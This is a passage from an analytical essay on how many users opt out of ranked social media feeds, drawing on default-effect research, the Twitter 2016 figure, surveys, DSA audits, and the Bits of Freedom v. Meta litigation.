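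Maier and colleagues acknowledge that an average near zero does not mean every nudge fails. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that their correction assumes true effects are spread symmetrically around the average. This implies that there are many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired, but 91% of the published estimates are positive. Another explanation is that most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, the effects that go in the expected direction average 0.26.

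Defaults are plausibly among the few nudges with large effects. Publication bias is unlikely to explain a fifty-point jump in a company's pension enrolment, but it is a reason not to expect a 27-point effect everywhere. Effects also vary by subject. Jachimowicz and colleagues found smaller default effects in environmental decisions, and Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found no evidence, after adjusting for publication bias, that nudges and similar unpaid interventions effectively mitigate climate change.

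In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the results of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services. Across 126 trials and 23 million people, the average nudge raised the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. They estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap.

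This gap does not show that default effects shrink outside universities, because government units could seldom change a default, and DellaVigna and Linos excluded the one trial that did. Most of the remaining trials tested simpler letters, reminders and similar messages. The 1.4 points are therefore a better guide to what happens when a platform or regulator merely tells people that an opt-out exists. Like the Dutch letters, such a message would probably change few people's behaviour.

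### Search engines: inertia or preference?

Choosing a search engine is more like choosing a feed than choosing a pension is, because people use search engines and feeds every day and can switch in seconds. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to find out why most people use Google. They recruited American desktop computer users to install a browser extension that recorded their searches, and analysed data from 1,461 who kept it for two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start, and the rest used Microsoft's Bing.

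The researchers assigned the Google users at random to a control group or to one of three treatments:

| Treatment | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Picked a default search engine, with help to set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Default change | Received $10 to use Bing for two days, with no later reminder | 81% accepted, and after two months Bing had 46% of their searches |
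| Paid trial | Received $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then made an active choice | At $10, 58% switched, and a third of those then chose to stay |

An active choice depends on what people believe about the alternatives, and those beliefs can be wrong when someone has never tried them. The active-choice result therefore may not show that people simply prefer Google. In the paid trial, many people changed their minds once they had used Bing. Of those who stayed with it and answered a later survey, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

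The default change also involved inertia. Two months later, Bing had 46% of searches among people who had accepted the two-day offer, but about 35% among people who had completed the paid trial and then had to choose. The 11-point difference gives a rough idea of how many people stayed with Bing only because nobody asked them to choose again. It may be an underestimate, since a two-week offer would tend to attract people who minded Bing less. In a survey of those who had stayed after the default change, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing.

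Allcott and colleagues estimate from these results that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine, and that switching costs are negligible for the rest. If the same is true of feeds, making an opt-out quicker to use would achieve less than getting people to think about it. Their model predicts that a choice screen in Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points, but would leave the average user $73 a year worse off, because many people would stay with an engine they liked much less. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

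The $10 trial also tested whether people leave when a ranking gets worse. For some participants, the extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page of Bing. They rated Bing's quality lower and clicked the top result less often. Yet Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 points, a change that could be due to chance, although the data are also consistent with a fall of about 9 points. Allcott and colleagues note that internal experiments at Google, described in a 2024 court ruling, also suggested that much worse results would cost the company little revenue. These findings suggest that responsiveness to search quality, in the earlier model of platform profits, is low.

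The participants came from a paid-survey site and were younger and better educated than the average American adult. People who take surveys for money may also be unusually willing to change search engine for $10. Neither point explains the difference between the active-choice and paid-trial groups, since both came from the same pool.

### Tracking prompts and cookie banners

Until April 2021, iPhone apps could track people across other companies' apps unless the user changed a setting on the device. Since then, Apple has required each app to ask permission through a standard prompt. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) analysed billions of advertising views in 19 countries. In the United States, the share of Apple traffic that advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18%. Advertisers paid 51% more for trackable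 views, so the change cost publishers an estimated 21% of their advertising revenue from Apple users.

The 18% is the share of views that can be tracked, which is lower than the share of people who agree when an app asks them. A view can be tracked only if the user is an adult who has not blocked all such requests on the device, the app asks, and the user says yes. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of views come from adults, 75% of those adults allow requests, apps ask 60% of the people they could, and 42% of those agree. Multiplying the four shares gives 18%.

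Consent rates among people who see the prompt are higher, but they vary by source. Adjust, a company that measures advertising in apps, reported an average of 35% for the second quarter of 2025, while its competitor AppsFlyer put worldwide consent at 50% in the same year.

Wording affects people's answers even when they have to choose. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 adults in the United States and Britain either the prompt that Apple requires of other companies or the one it uses for personalised advertising in its own apps. The prompt for other companies lowered consent by 12.4 percentage points compared with Apple's own.

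In experiments, many people ignore cookie banners, which ask website visitors for permission to store tracking data. Kraft and colleagues summarise two studies. Utz and colleagues (2019) ran field experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. Between 4% and 42% of visitors responded to the banner, depending on its design, and between 67% and 83% of those who responded gave consent. Nouwens and colleagues (2020) showed eight designs to 40 Americans, who consented 55% of the time overall and 77% of the time when the banner had no button for refusing straight away. The second study was very small, but both suggest that a banner's design can affect the answer as much as people's views about privacy do.

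Asking people to choose therefore had a large effect on tracking and almost none on Google's market share. A likely reason is that people can see what they gain from Google but not what they gain from letting an app track them elsewhere. A ranked feed resembles both cases, because it gives users a personalised selection and uses their data to produce it. Users might respond very differently to a prompt offering "posts chosen for you" than to one requesting permission to profile them, even if both controlled the same setting.

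### What low uptake can and cannot show

Someone who never opts out may like the ranked feed, may not know about the switch, or may think that changing feeds isn't worth the trouble. Uptake is roughly the share of people who know about the switch, times the share of those who would prefer the other feed, times the share of those who then act. The table gives three invented cases in which uptake is 2%.

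| Case | Know of the switch | Prefer the other feed | Act on it | Uptake | Rise in uptake if 10 points more people prefer the other feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few dislike the ranking | 100% | 2% | 100% | 2% | 10 points |
| Few know | 5% | 40% | 100% | 2% | 0.5 points |
| Few bother | 100% | 40% | 5% | 2% | 0.5 points |

The last column matters most for the ranking objective. When few people know of the switch or bother to use it, a worse ranking barely changes uptake, so the default effect reduces both uptake and how much uptake responds to ranking quality. The calculation leaves out that a much worse feed may also make people look harder for the switch, which would make the last two figures larger.

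Low uptake does show that few people are leaving the ranked feed now, and therefore that opt-outs are costing the company little. It is better evidence of people's preferences if the platform has made the switch prominent, easy and lasting. Even then, many of those who stay may be almost indifferent, and uptake doesn't distinguish them from people with strong preferences. In the search experiment, a payment of $1 gave Bing 31% of searches during the two-week trial, while a payment of $25 still left Google with 26%.

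Researchers can distinguish these cases by experiment. Telling a random group about the switch, without making them choose, should raise uptake sharply if ignorance is the main obstacle. An active choice, which requires people to choose, removes both ignorance of the switch and most of the effort of using it. In the table, it would leave uptake at 2% in the first case and raise it to about 40% in the other two, provided that people who hadn't known about the switch had similar tastes to those who had.

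A randomised default can show how many people would stay with either feed. Suppose that 2% of people who start with a ranked feed switch to a chronological one, and 30% of those who start with a chronological feed switch to the ranked one. About 68% would then keep whichever feed they were given. Their behaviour is weak evidence of which feed they would prefer, but a company that cited the 98% who stayed with its ranked feed as satisfied users would be including all of them.

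Researchers can test whether people misjudge a feed they have never used by paying them to try it for several weeks and then making them choose with no payment attached. An ordinary survey cannot test this because many respondents have had no chance to form an opinion of the feed.

### How a feed differs from a pension or a search engine

People may think about their pension only once every several years, and the results of a bad choice appear decades later. Users of a feed see what it shows them every time they open it, so inattention should fade faster, and the default should have less effect on people who actively dislike what they see.

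Frequent use could also make people less likely to opt out. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), by White, Jiang and Albarracín, reports four experiments in which defaults had a larger effect when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. Someone who opens an app for a minute in a queue is unlikely to spend that minute comparing ways of ordering posts.

A feed is also harder to judge from a short trial than a search engine is. Bing works as well on the first day for a new user as for someone who has used it before, but the quality of a chronological feed depends on which accounts the user follows. People who have relied on the ranking for years may have let that list get out of date, in which case the chronological feed will look worse than it would if they updated the list. A two-day trial could put them off a feed they would have liked after a month.

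Search users usually know what they are looking for and can tell whether they have found it. With a feed, people may keep scrolling through posts they later wish they had skipped, as in the earlier model of a user with an impulsive and a reflective side. Even an informed choice after a long trial might reflect the impulsive side, so it would not show which feed was better for the person.

Finally, Microsoft competes with Google and offers people rewards for searching with Bing. A platform has no similar reason to persuade people to try its chronological feed, because it also owns the ranked feed and probably earns more from it.

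## How many people have left the ranked feed

Platforms can see which of their users have left the ranked feed, but they have rarely published the number. The best-known figure comes from Twitter and is ten years old. Surveys produce much higher figures, though they record what people say they do or would do. There seems to be no public figure for the opt-outs that the DSA requires.

### Twitter in 2016

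Until early 2016, Twitter showed nearly all posts from followed accounts, newest first. When news leaked that February that the company planned to rank them, longtime users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. Twitter went ahead but let people opt out. In its first-quarter results, quoted by VentureBeat, Twitter described the opt-out rate as "extremely low (about 2%)". Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, then corrected this to less than 2%.

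The company presented the low opt-out rate as good news. It also reported that people with the new timeline were posting, reposting, replying and liking more, and called this a sign that the timeline improved their experience. VentureBeat pointed out that some users might not have noticed the change and others might not have known they could reverse it.

The change was easy to miss. Slate's early 2017 article *Twitter’s New Order* explains that the software put a handful of ranked posts at the top of the feed when someone returned after a few hours away. The rest of the feed was still chronological, and refreshing it pushed the ranked posts out of view. Deepak Rao, who managed the timeline, told Slate that the company had deliberately made the ranked posts blend in. People who disliked the ranking could scroll past those posts, so they had little reason to look for a setting to turn it off.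 X now ranks the whole "For You" feed, so the 2016 figure is a poor guide to how many people would leave it.

It is also unclear whether the 2% is a share of all users or only of those who had the new timeline. Slate gives it as a share of all users. Twitter had 319 million monthly users by then, so a rate just under 2% would mean about six million people. But in the company's results, the figure follows a sentence about "users with the new timeline". If only half of all users had the new timeline when Twitter did the count, 2% of them would be 1% of all users.

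The count covers at most the first few months. Uptake may have risen later, as enrolment did in the pension studies, or fallen, if people tried the old order and returned to the ranked feed. A year later, Slate still used the same figure, although Twitter had given it unusual access for the article.

Uptake this low has little effect on the total time users spend on a platform. If 2% of users left the ranked feed and each then spent 20% less time on the platform, as in Facebook's tests, the total would fall by 0.4%, assuming those users had previously spent an average amount of time there.

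### What people say they would choose

*Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) reports a survey of 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States, conducted in October and November 2022, before any platform had to offer an opt-out under the DSA. When asked which kind of social media feed they would prefer, about 38% of respondents chose recommendations based on what they had watched or read before, 18% chose recommendations based on the choices of similar users, 19.4% chose content in random order, and 24.7% did not know. Among those who stated a preference, about 26% rejected personalisation by choosing random order.

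The answers varied little between platforms. When the survey repeated the question for each platform that people used, the share choosing random order ranged from 16.1% for Kwai, a short-video app, to 20.9% for Facebook.

Unlike people deciding whether to opt out in practice, survey respondents saw the options side by side with none preselected, and they gave up nothing by answering. The paper acknowledges that people often fail to act on stated intentions, and that some respondents may not have understood what a feed without personalisation would be like.

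The wording could have raised or lowered the figure. Large platforms usually offer a chronological or popular feed as the alternative, and random order may sound worse than either. Some people who would switch to a chronological feed may therefore have picked a personalised one. Others may have chosen "random" only to express dislike of algorithms.

The survey's figure and Twitter's count could both be right, because people who would prefer another feed may not know about the switch or use it. If 19.4% of users would prefer another feed, a third of them knew about the switch and a third of those used it, uptake would be about 2%. This example does not measure the real gap, since the survey and Twitter's count cover different people, feeds and years.

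The survey also shows who would probably leave. People's opinion of automatic recommendations mattered most, with each extra point in favour of them on a five-point scale cutting the odds of choosing the random feed by more than half. Greater awareness of how recommendations work raised the odds by 17% per point, and greater concern about privacy raised them by 20%. Germans were the most likely to reject personalisation and Brazilians the least, so uptake in one country may be a poor guide to uptake in another.

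Believing that social media harms health, democracy or relationships made no clear difference to whether people rejected personalisation. The analysis held trust in platforms and opinions of recommendations constant, so such beliefs could still matter by changing those. But if the finding holds for behaviour, a company that tracked its opt-outs would learn more about distaste for recommendations than about worries over misinformation or isolation. People who used social media less often were also somewhat more likely to reject personalisation, so a platform would lose less if they left the ranked feed than if the same number of average users did.

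A different question produced a much larger majority. People v. Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender* reports a May 2024 YouGov poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, in which 61% wanted platforms to stop profiling people by default and to base feeds on what users decide they want to see, while 9% were opposed. People v. Big Tech campaigns against profiling and commissioned the poll with two other groups. A feed that people choose sounds far more attractive than a random one, which probably explains much of the difference. The question was also about what companies should do for everyone, and people can support a new default without ever having looked for the opt-out setting.

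### The missing European figures

The first very large platforms had to offer a feed option not based on profiling from August 2023. The European Commission names TikTok, Facebook and Instagram among those that let people turn personalisation off. Platforms must also publish risk assessments and independent audits, which are obvious places to look for a count of the people who have done so.

According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, auditors examined compliance with Articles 27 and 38. Neither article requires a minimum number of users to opt out, so a platform could pass even if nobody had done so.

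The few numbers in the risk assessments are hard to interpret. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the assessments by Meta and TikTok with internal documents from American lawsuits. TikTok's 2025 assessment reported that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered hashtags or keywords by March of that year. Chapman and Steinberg observe that nobody can tell from this figure whether the tool works.

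TikTok is legally a very large platform, so it must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and no more than about 6% of them had used the keyword filter. If it had 150 million, the share would be under 2%. The filter only adjusts the feed, so using it does not count as opting out.

Companies measure how many people adopt their optional tools. In the documents that Chapman and Steinberg examined, take-up of screen-time limits, break reminders and parental controls was often below 2% of users under 18. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on an optional break reminder. TikTok's managers approved screen-time tools on condition that they reduced time on the app by no more than 5%, and staff ran A/B tests to check this. Most of this material comes from the plaintiffs, and the companies have not yet presented their full case.

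None of these tools is an opt-out from the ranked feed, so their low take-up cannot replace the missing figure. But similar records for the feed switch would show how many people leave and how much less time they then spend on the platform, which are two of the main quantities in the earlier model of platform profits.

The Commission may not have such records. Fabbri, in *Ineffective by design*, quotes an invitation to tender from August 2025, two years after the first platforms had to comply. The Commission wanted outside experts to model how people use recommender systems, including "how often users interact with options to better control their recommendations". The tender mentioned switching to a feed without profiling. Fabbri takes the tender as a sign that the Commission is still building the knowledge it needs to enforce these rules.

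A Dutch court case has made it possible to measure how the design of an opt-out affects uptake. Since January 2026, Facebook and Instagram have had to remember Dutch users' choice of feed between sessions, which they do not have to do elsewhere in the EU. Meta could compare the change in uptake in the Netherlands with the change in neighbouring countries. Meta also left about 4% of users on the old interface until at least mid-March, saying that it needed to fix bugs. If it picked those users at random, they would make a better comparison group. No results from either comparison seem to be public.

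### China's switches

China required an opt-out before the EU did, in rules on algorithmic recommendation that took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 17, which CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* gives in translation, requires providers to offer either an option that does not target personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. TechNode's *Recommendation algorithms for Chinese apps can now be turned off* (2022) reported that month that apps including Douyin (TikTok's Chinese counterpart), Taobao (shopping) and WeChat (messaging) had a switch.

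There seems to be no public count of how many people have used these switches. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang told Project Syndicate she guessed that most Chinese consumers would not opt out, because they would not bother or would not realise they could.

By contrast, in a survey from December 2021, before the rules took effect, over 45% of respondents said they usually turned off personalised recommendations to avoid harm from algorithms. Xu and Cheng (2022), in *算法悖论与制度因应* ("Algorithmic paradoxes and institutional responses"), distributed 15 million questionnaires through the payment app Alipay and a survey website, and received 6,941 valid replies.

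The 45% figure is hard to accept as a measure of uptake, given the same people's other answers. Only 29% wanted to turn off product recommendations based on traits such as their sex, location and browsing history, and 7% wanted everyone to see the same advertisements. About 56% had little or no idea whether companies used algorithms. Many of the 45% may have been thinking of a single app, or of a setting they had once changed, and some may have given the answer that sounded most prudent.

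Roughly one in 2,160 questionnaires received a valid reply. Xu and Cheng argue that the sample is still sound because it covers a wide range of ages, regions and incomes. But two thirds of the respondents were men, and people who answer a questionnaire about algorithms probably care more about them than people who ignore it. Xu and Cheng present the results as a snapshot from before the rules and planned to repeat the survey.

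*How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) describes a trial planned at Peking University, with 1,200 Douyin users assigned at random to three equal groups. Two groups would read two messages a week apart, in opposite orders. One message said that turning off recommendations could reduce overuse, and the other said that it could broaden the information users saw. The third group would read unrelated text. The researchers would then check people's settings by asking for screenshots, and follow them for several weeks to see who turned recommendations back on. The public trial register has no results.

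Screenshots are much better evidence than memory, but collecting them could change what people do. Everyone in the trial, including the control group, has to open the settings page, which many Douyin users may never have seen. The control group would probably turn recommendations off more often than ordinary users do. The difference between groups would still show the effect of the messages if it was large enough. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect a gap of about ten percentage points, assuming about half of users turn recommendations off. If only about 2% did, they could detect a gap of about three points, which is still twice the average effect in the American government trials.

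### Why the figures do not form a series

| Figure | Date | Out of whom | Default at the time | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% opted out | Early 2016 | All Twitter users, according to Slate | Partly ranked feed | Company count |
| Over 45% turn recommendations off | December 2021 | 6,941 people in China | Personalised feeds in most apps | Self-report |
| 19.4% would choose random order | Late 2022 | 6,217 people in six countries | None in the question | Stated preference |
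| 61% want no profiling by default | May 2024 | 4,182 adults in three EU countries | Ranked feed with an opt-out | Opinion on policy |
| 2.6 million filtered words | March 2025 | TikTok users in the EU, total not given | Ranked feed with an opt-out | Company count |

Only the first row is a company's count of people who left a ranked feed, so the table doesn't show a trend. The 24% of an X sample who were on the chronological feed in 2023 isn't directly comparable with Twitter's earlier figure, because the 24% is a share of people in an experiment and Twitter's figure is a share of all users.

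A platform can report very different opt-out rates depending on which users it counts. Suppose a platform has 200 million accounts, of which 100 million are active in a given month and 50 million on a given day. Three million accounts have the ranked feed switched off, including two million of the monthly users and 600,000 of the daily ones. The opt-out rate is then 1.5% for all accounts, 2% for monthly users and 1.2% for daily users. If only eight million of the monthly users have ever opened the settings page that contains the switch, the rate among them is 25%. The company could quote 1.2% to show that users are satisfied with its ranking, or 25% to show that its controls work well.

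How to count the people who have left the ranked feed also depends on the form of the control. TikTok's switch in the EU replaces the personalised "For You" feed with popular videos from the user's area and around the world, while posts from followed accounts appear in a separate chronological feed, according to PhoneArena's *TikTok adapts to EU digital rules*. A user who leaves the switch alone but watches only the "Following" tab has in practice left the ranked feed, but a count of people who used the switch would not include them. Bluesky and Threads let people keep several feeds as tabs and move between them in one visit, so the share of viewing time spent in each feed would be more informative there than the share of people who have ever opened an alternative.

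If the app returns to the ranked feed whenever it closes, a midnight check of settings can count someone as a ranked-feed user even if they chose the chronological feed every morning for a month. A count of everyone who chose the chronological feed at least once that month would include them, but it would also include anyone who tapped it once by accident.

Lasting settings have the opposite problem, because people can forget about them. In 2024 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that whenever the company had tested a feed of followed accounts only, some people were happy with it and others forgot they were in it, according to Social Media Today. This suggests that inertia can keep people in an alternative feed just as it keeps them in the ranked one. A count of lasting settings therefore includes some people who no longer know they have a choice. Counting the choices made at each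 visit avoids this, but it misses people who want the other feed and have grown tired of asking for it.

Mosseri also said that people in the feed used Instagram less and less over time. He gave no figures, and it is unclear whether these people had chosen the feed or the company had assigned them to it. But if people who opt out do use Instagram less and less, some will no longer be counted as active users, and measured uptake could fall even if nobody had gone back to the ranked feed.

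Responsiveness is even harder to measure from outside than uptake. Suppose a platform with 100 million monthly users gives more weight to replies, and uptake rises from 2.0% to 2.1%, or by 100,000 people. The company could easily detect the change with an A/B test. A survey of 6,000 users would miss it even if everyone answered accurately, because each figure would have a margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points.

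## How platforms and laws present the choice

The way an app offers an alternative to its ranked feed affects how many people switch. Platforms design this option themselves, although they probably earn less from the people who use it. In Europe, campaigners have taken Meta to court over its design and complained to a regulator about YouTube's. Some newer laws require platforms to ask people to choose a feed, or to start them on a different one.

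### Hidden, temporary and costly switches

A platform can weaken an opt-out by putting the switch deep in the settings or giving it a label that means little. EDRi, a Brussels-based association of digital rights groups, says in its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) that Facebook called its non-profiled option "Feeds" without explaining the term. Someone who saw that label would have no reason to connect it with profiling.

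A platform can also make the choice temporary, so that the ranked feed returns whenever the user closes the app. Choosing again takes little effort, but even if few users fail to do so each time, the losses add up. Suppose users who chose the chronological feed last time have a 90% chance of choosing it next time. After they have opened the app twenty more times, which might take two days, only about 12% will have chosen it every time.

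A platform can also attach a loss to the opt-out, such as a missing feature. People who dislike the ranking more than they would miss the feature will still opt out, but others will stay. Suppose a user would gain 3 from leaving the ranked feed but lose 5 with the feature. They would stay even if a change in the ranking raised the gain to 4, so the platform could make their feed worse without prompting them to opt out. The loss therefore reduces both the number of people who opt out and how much that number responds to changes in the ranking.

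### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

In September 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over the feed controls on Facebook and Instagram. A national election was due on 29 October, so the group used summary proceedings, in which a Dutch court can quickly order provisional measures. It complained that users could not easily find the feed that did not use profiling, that the apps kept returning them to the profiled feed, and that those who opted out got fewer functions.

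The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38 of the DSA. Meta's apps restored profiling at the start of each session and when someone moved between sections, for example from the home page to Reels, the section for short videos. According to Fabbri, the court did not accept that a user who changes section is deliberately choosing to restore profiling. It also found that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and conflicts with Article 25.

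According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment (2026), Meta had two weeks to ensure that a user's choice persisted when they moved between sections or closed and reopened the app. By the same deadline, it had to make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible on Facebook's home page, in the Reels sections of both platforms, and on the home page of Instagram's Android app. If it failed, it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

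Meta argued that any order should end with the election, because the matter would then no longer be urgent. It also said that the changes were radical and would take at least six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, any order would have expired before Meta had to comply with it.

Meta also said that the European Commission and European regulators should decide the issue, rather than courts in individual countries. This has some practical force, because national rulings could leave a platform with a different interface in each country. But Fabbri considers the argument legally unsound, and the Commission had not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3) that the Dutch court could have followed.

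On 28 October, the day before the election, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, so Dutch voters did not get the new design in time. Meta introduced it on 6 January 2026. That was 96 days after the original ruling, little more than half the shortest time the company had said it needed.

Shortly before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it would pursue them in full proceedings. The appeal judgment of 10 March therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the case was urgent by nature because it aimed to stop a continuing breach and protect users' freedom to gather information. The election had added to the urgency, but the case would have been urgent without it.

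Bits of Freedom had also appealed, asking for a penalty cap of €100 million. The court doubled the cap to €10 million, reasoning that the old one gave a company as wealthy as Meta too little incentive to comply. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new cap after 100 days of non-compliance, up from 50.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Meta earns €80 a year from each of ten million Dutch users. If a lasting choice led another 5% of them to leave the ranked feed, and Meta earned a quarter less from each user who left, the redesign would cost it €10 million a year. Under the old cap, paying the full penalty would have cost less than complying for one year. Under the new cap, the two would cost the same, although a company that refused to comply would also risk further orders.

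The court rejected a complaint about Instagram's iPhone app, where users reach the non-profiled feed through a small downward arrow beside the words "For You". The judges found it plausible that people recognise the arrow as a dropdown menu, but they cited no user tests. People who recognise the arrow may still not know that the menu contains a feed without profiling.

The complaint about missing functions also failed, for a procedural reason. Bits of Freedom had not attached a specific claim to it, so the court did not decide whether a platform may remove functions from people who opt out. The Dutch case did make the switch easier to reach and the choice permanent.

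On 21 May, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but will not re-examine the facts. If Meta wins, it may be able to restore the interface it uses in the rest of the EU.

### A natural experiment in the Netherlands

The redesign created a natural experiment, because Meta changed the switch for Dutch users but not for users in neighbouring countries. Suppose uptake rose over six months from 1% to 3% in the Netherlands and from 1% to 1.3% in Belgium. If Dutch uptake would otherwise have followed the Belgian trend, the redesign added 1.7 percentage points.

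Dutch users may have first learned of the option from news about the lawsuit, which complicates this comparison. Meta also made the switch easier to find at the same time as it made the choice persist, so the national figures cannot separate the two effects. When choices persist, any count based on settings automatically rises, so the share of viewing time in each feed would be a better measure.

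Comparing other users with the 4% who kept the old interface for longer would help account for the effect of publicity, since both groups could read the same news. But if the technical problems Meta cited affected certain phones or app versions, the 4% may have differed from other users in ways that also affect their choice of feed.

The same comparison between countries could show whether an easier switch makes people more responsive to the ranking. If Meta gave replies more weight throughout the EU, and uptake then rose by 0.4 points in the Netherlands but only 0.1 points in Belgium, Dutch users would be four times as responsive. In the earlier model of platform profits, this would give Meta a reason to push engagement less hard, but a weak one while only one small market has the easier switch. Meta could also change the weights only for Dutch users.

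No results appear to be public yet. If Meta wins in the Supreme Court and brings back the temporary setting, the change could create another natural experiment. The company could see how many people keep choosing the non-profiled feed once they have to select it at every visit.

### YouTube's watch history

In a complaint sent to the Belgian telecoms regulator in March 2026, EDRi says that YouTube users can get recommendations without profiling only by turning off their watch history. People use this history to find videos they have already watched, so they lose that function if they opt out.

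In February 2026 EDRi found that turning off the history took at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app, while turning it back on took two clicks. Users saw no mention of a non-profiled option at any step, but they did see a warning that they might lose personalised features in other Google services.

People who complete these steps see a blank home page with a permanent invitation to turn their history back on. YouTube still recommends videos beside the one they are watching, and EDRi presumes it does so without profiling. EDRi argues that the blank page breaches Article 38, which requires an option not based on profiling for each recommender system. It also objects that YouTube keeps asking people to reconsider a choice they have already made.

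The objection to losing the history seems the strongest, because YouTube could keep a list of watched videos for the user's reference without using it to rank anything. The objection to the blank page is less clear-cut, because some people who want to watch less may prefer a blank page, though it gives others no way to browse. EDRi proposes that YouTube fill the page with popular videos, put a menu for choosing the feed next to the search bar, and remember each person's choice on all their devices. It cites LinkedIn, where users can choose at the top of the feed between the most relevant and the most recent posts.

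EDRi also cites a European Commission study of manipulative design in which vulnerable users made inconsistent choices 50.9% of the time and average users 47.2%. EDRi presents this as evidence of unequal harm, but the gap is less than four points, and the figures more strongly suggest that average users have nearly as much trouble.

The complaint asks the Belgian regulator to refer the matter to the European Commission. Google's auditor, EY, had already accepted the history controls as compliant in 2024.

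### How auditors test the controls

The DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. In the first reports on the largest social platforms, published in late 2024, auditors reached different verdicts on similar controls. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, compared the audits of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube with the platforms' own documents, then checked the controls in each mobile app. In the audits, EY found that Instagram and YouTube complied with every part of Articles 27 and 38, while KPMG found that TikTok fell short on Article 38 and most of Article 27.

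KPMG took a stricter view of what counts as an option to influence the ranking. In its reading, the option must affect the main inputs, such as the record of a user's interactions, and be more than an ordinary action like tapping "like". A keyword filter does not qualify, because it removes posts from the pool without changing how the system ranks the rest. KPMG's narrower objection under Article 38 was that, for part of the audit period, TikTok had offered no non-personalised option for Stories, its short-lived posts.

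Fabbri concludes that the platforms' controls differ only slightly and that the verdicts depend mainly on how each auditor reads the law. Instagram disclosed 442 signals that affect its recommendations and 55 controls, and TikTok disclosed 170 signals and 22 controls, which is about eight signals per control on each platform. These counts don't measure how powerful each control is. On all three platforms, most controls let people reject content, for example by hiding a post or muting an account, and few let them request it. Fabbri also found a control over political content on Instagram that Meta had left out of its published description.

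A court can disagree with an auditor about whether feed controls are easy to reach. EY audited Facebook and Instagram for the period up to June 2024 and reported that users could reach the controls directly and easily. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that they could not do so in several parts of the apps. Meta may have changed the interface in between, or EY may have applied a lower standard than the court.

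*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how the auditors reached their conclusions. The audits followed an international standard whose methods come from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing staff and repeating procedures. These methods suit systems that change little from month to month, but platforms constantly retrain and adjust their recommenders.

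To test YouTube's options, EY changed them and compared the recommendations before and after, but did not report how much the recommendations had changed. For Facebook and Instagram, it checked that the controls existed and that users could reach them easily. KPMG reported that it could not get enough evidence to tell whether TikTok's options had worked properly throughout the year.

Solarova and colleagues point out that KPMG, which admitted the limits of its evidence, reached negative conclusions, while positive conclusions came with claims that lacked supporting figures. The comparison covers only two firms and four reports, so it may simply mean that KPMG was stricter. Even so, platforms choose their auditors, and such differences give them a reason to pick a lenient one.

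The audits also do not establish whether a non-profiled feed ignores the user's profile. Solarova and colleagues recommend tests with automated accounts that imitate users. For example, a tester could train one account on football and another on cooking, then switch both to the non-profiled feed from the same place at the same time. If their feeds differed more than those of two accounts with identical histories, the platform would probably still be using their histories. Testers would also need real people to find out whether users can find and understand the switch.

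### Prompts and new defaults

Even an opt-out that works well doesn't help people who never look for it. Several newer measures either change the default feed or ask users to choose one.

| Measure | Who it covers | Feed for someone who does nothing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act | Social media users over 16 | Depends on the design of the notice | Passed on 25 November 2026 |
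| Meta's settlement with US attorneys general | Facebook and Instagram users under 18 in most of the US | Ranked feed | Instagram is introducing the option |
| California's and New York's feed laws | Users under 18 | No personalised feed unless a parent consents | Enacted in 2024, with Meta suing California in 2025 |
| Irish recommender bill | Users of video-sharing platforms | No profiled feed for adults, no recommender for under-18s | Proposal |

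In *My feed, My Way*, Australia's prime minister and communications minister, Albanese and Wells, announced a draft law that would require platforms to offer every user a choice of default feed. Platforms would notify both new and existing users, who could then choose a feed with personalised recommendations or one limited to the friends and creators they follow. The government called this neither an opt-in nor an opt-out, according to ACS's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out of social media*.

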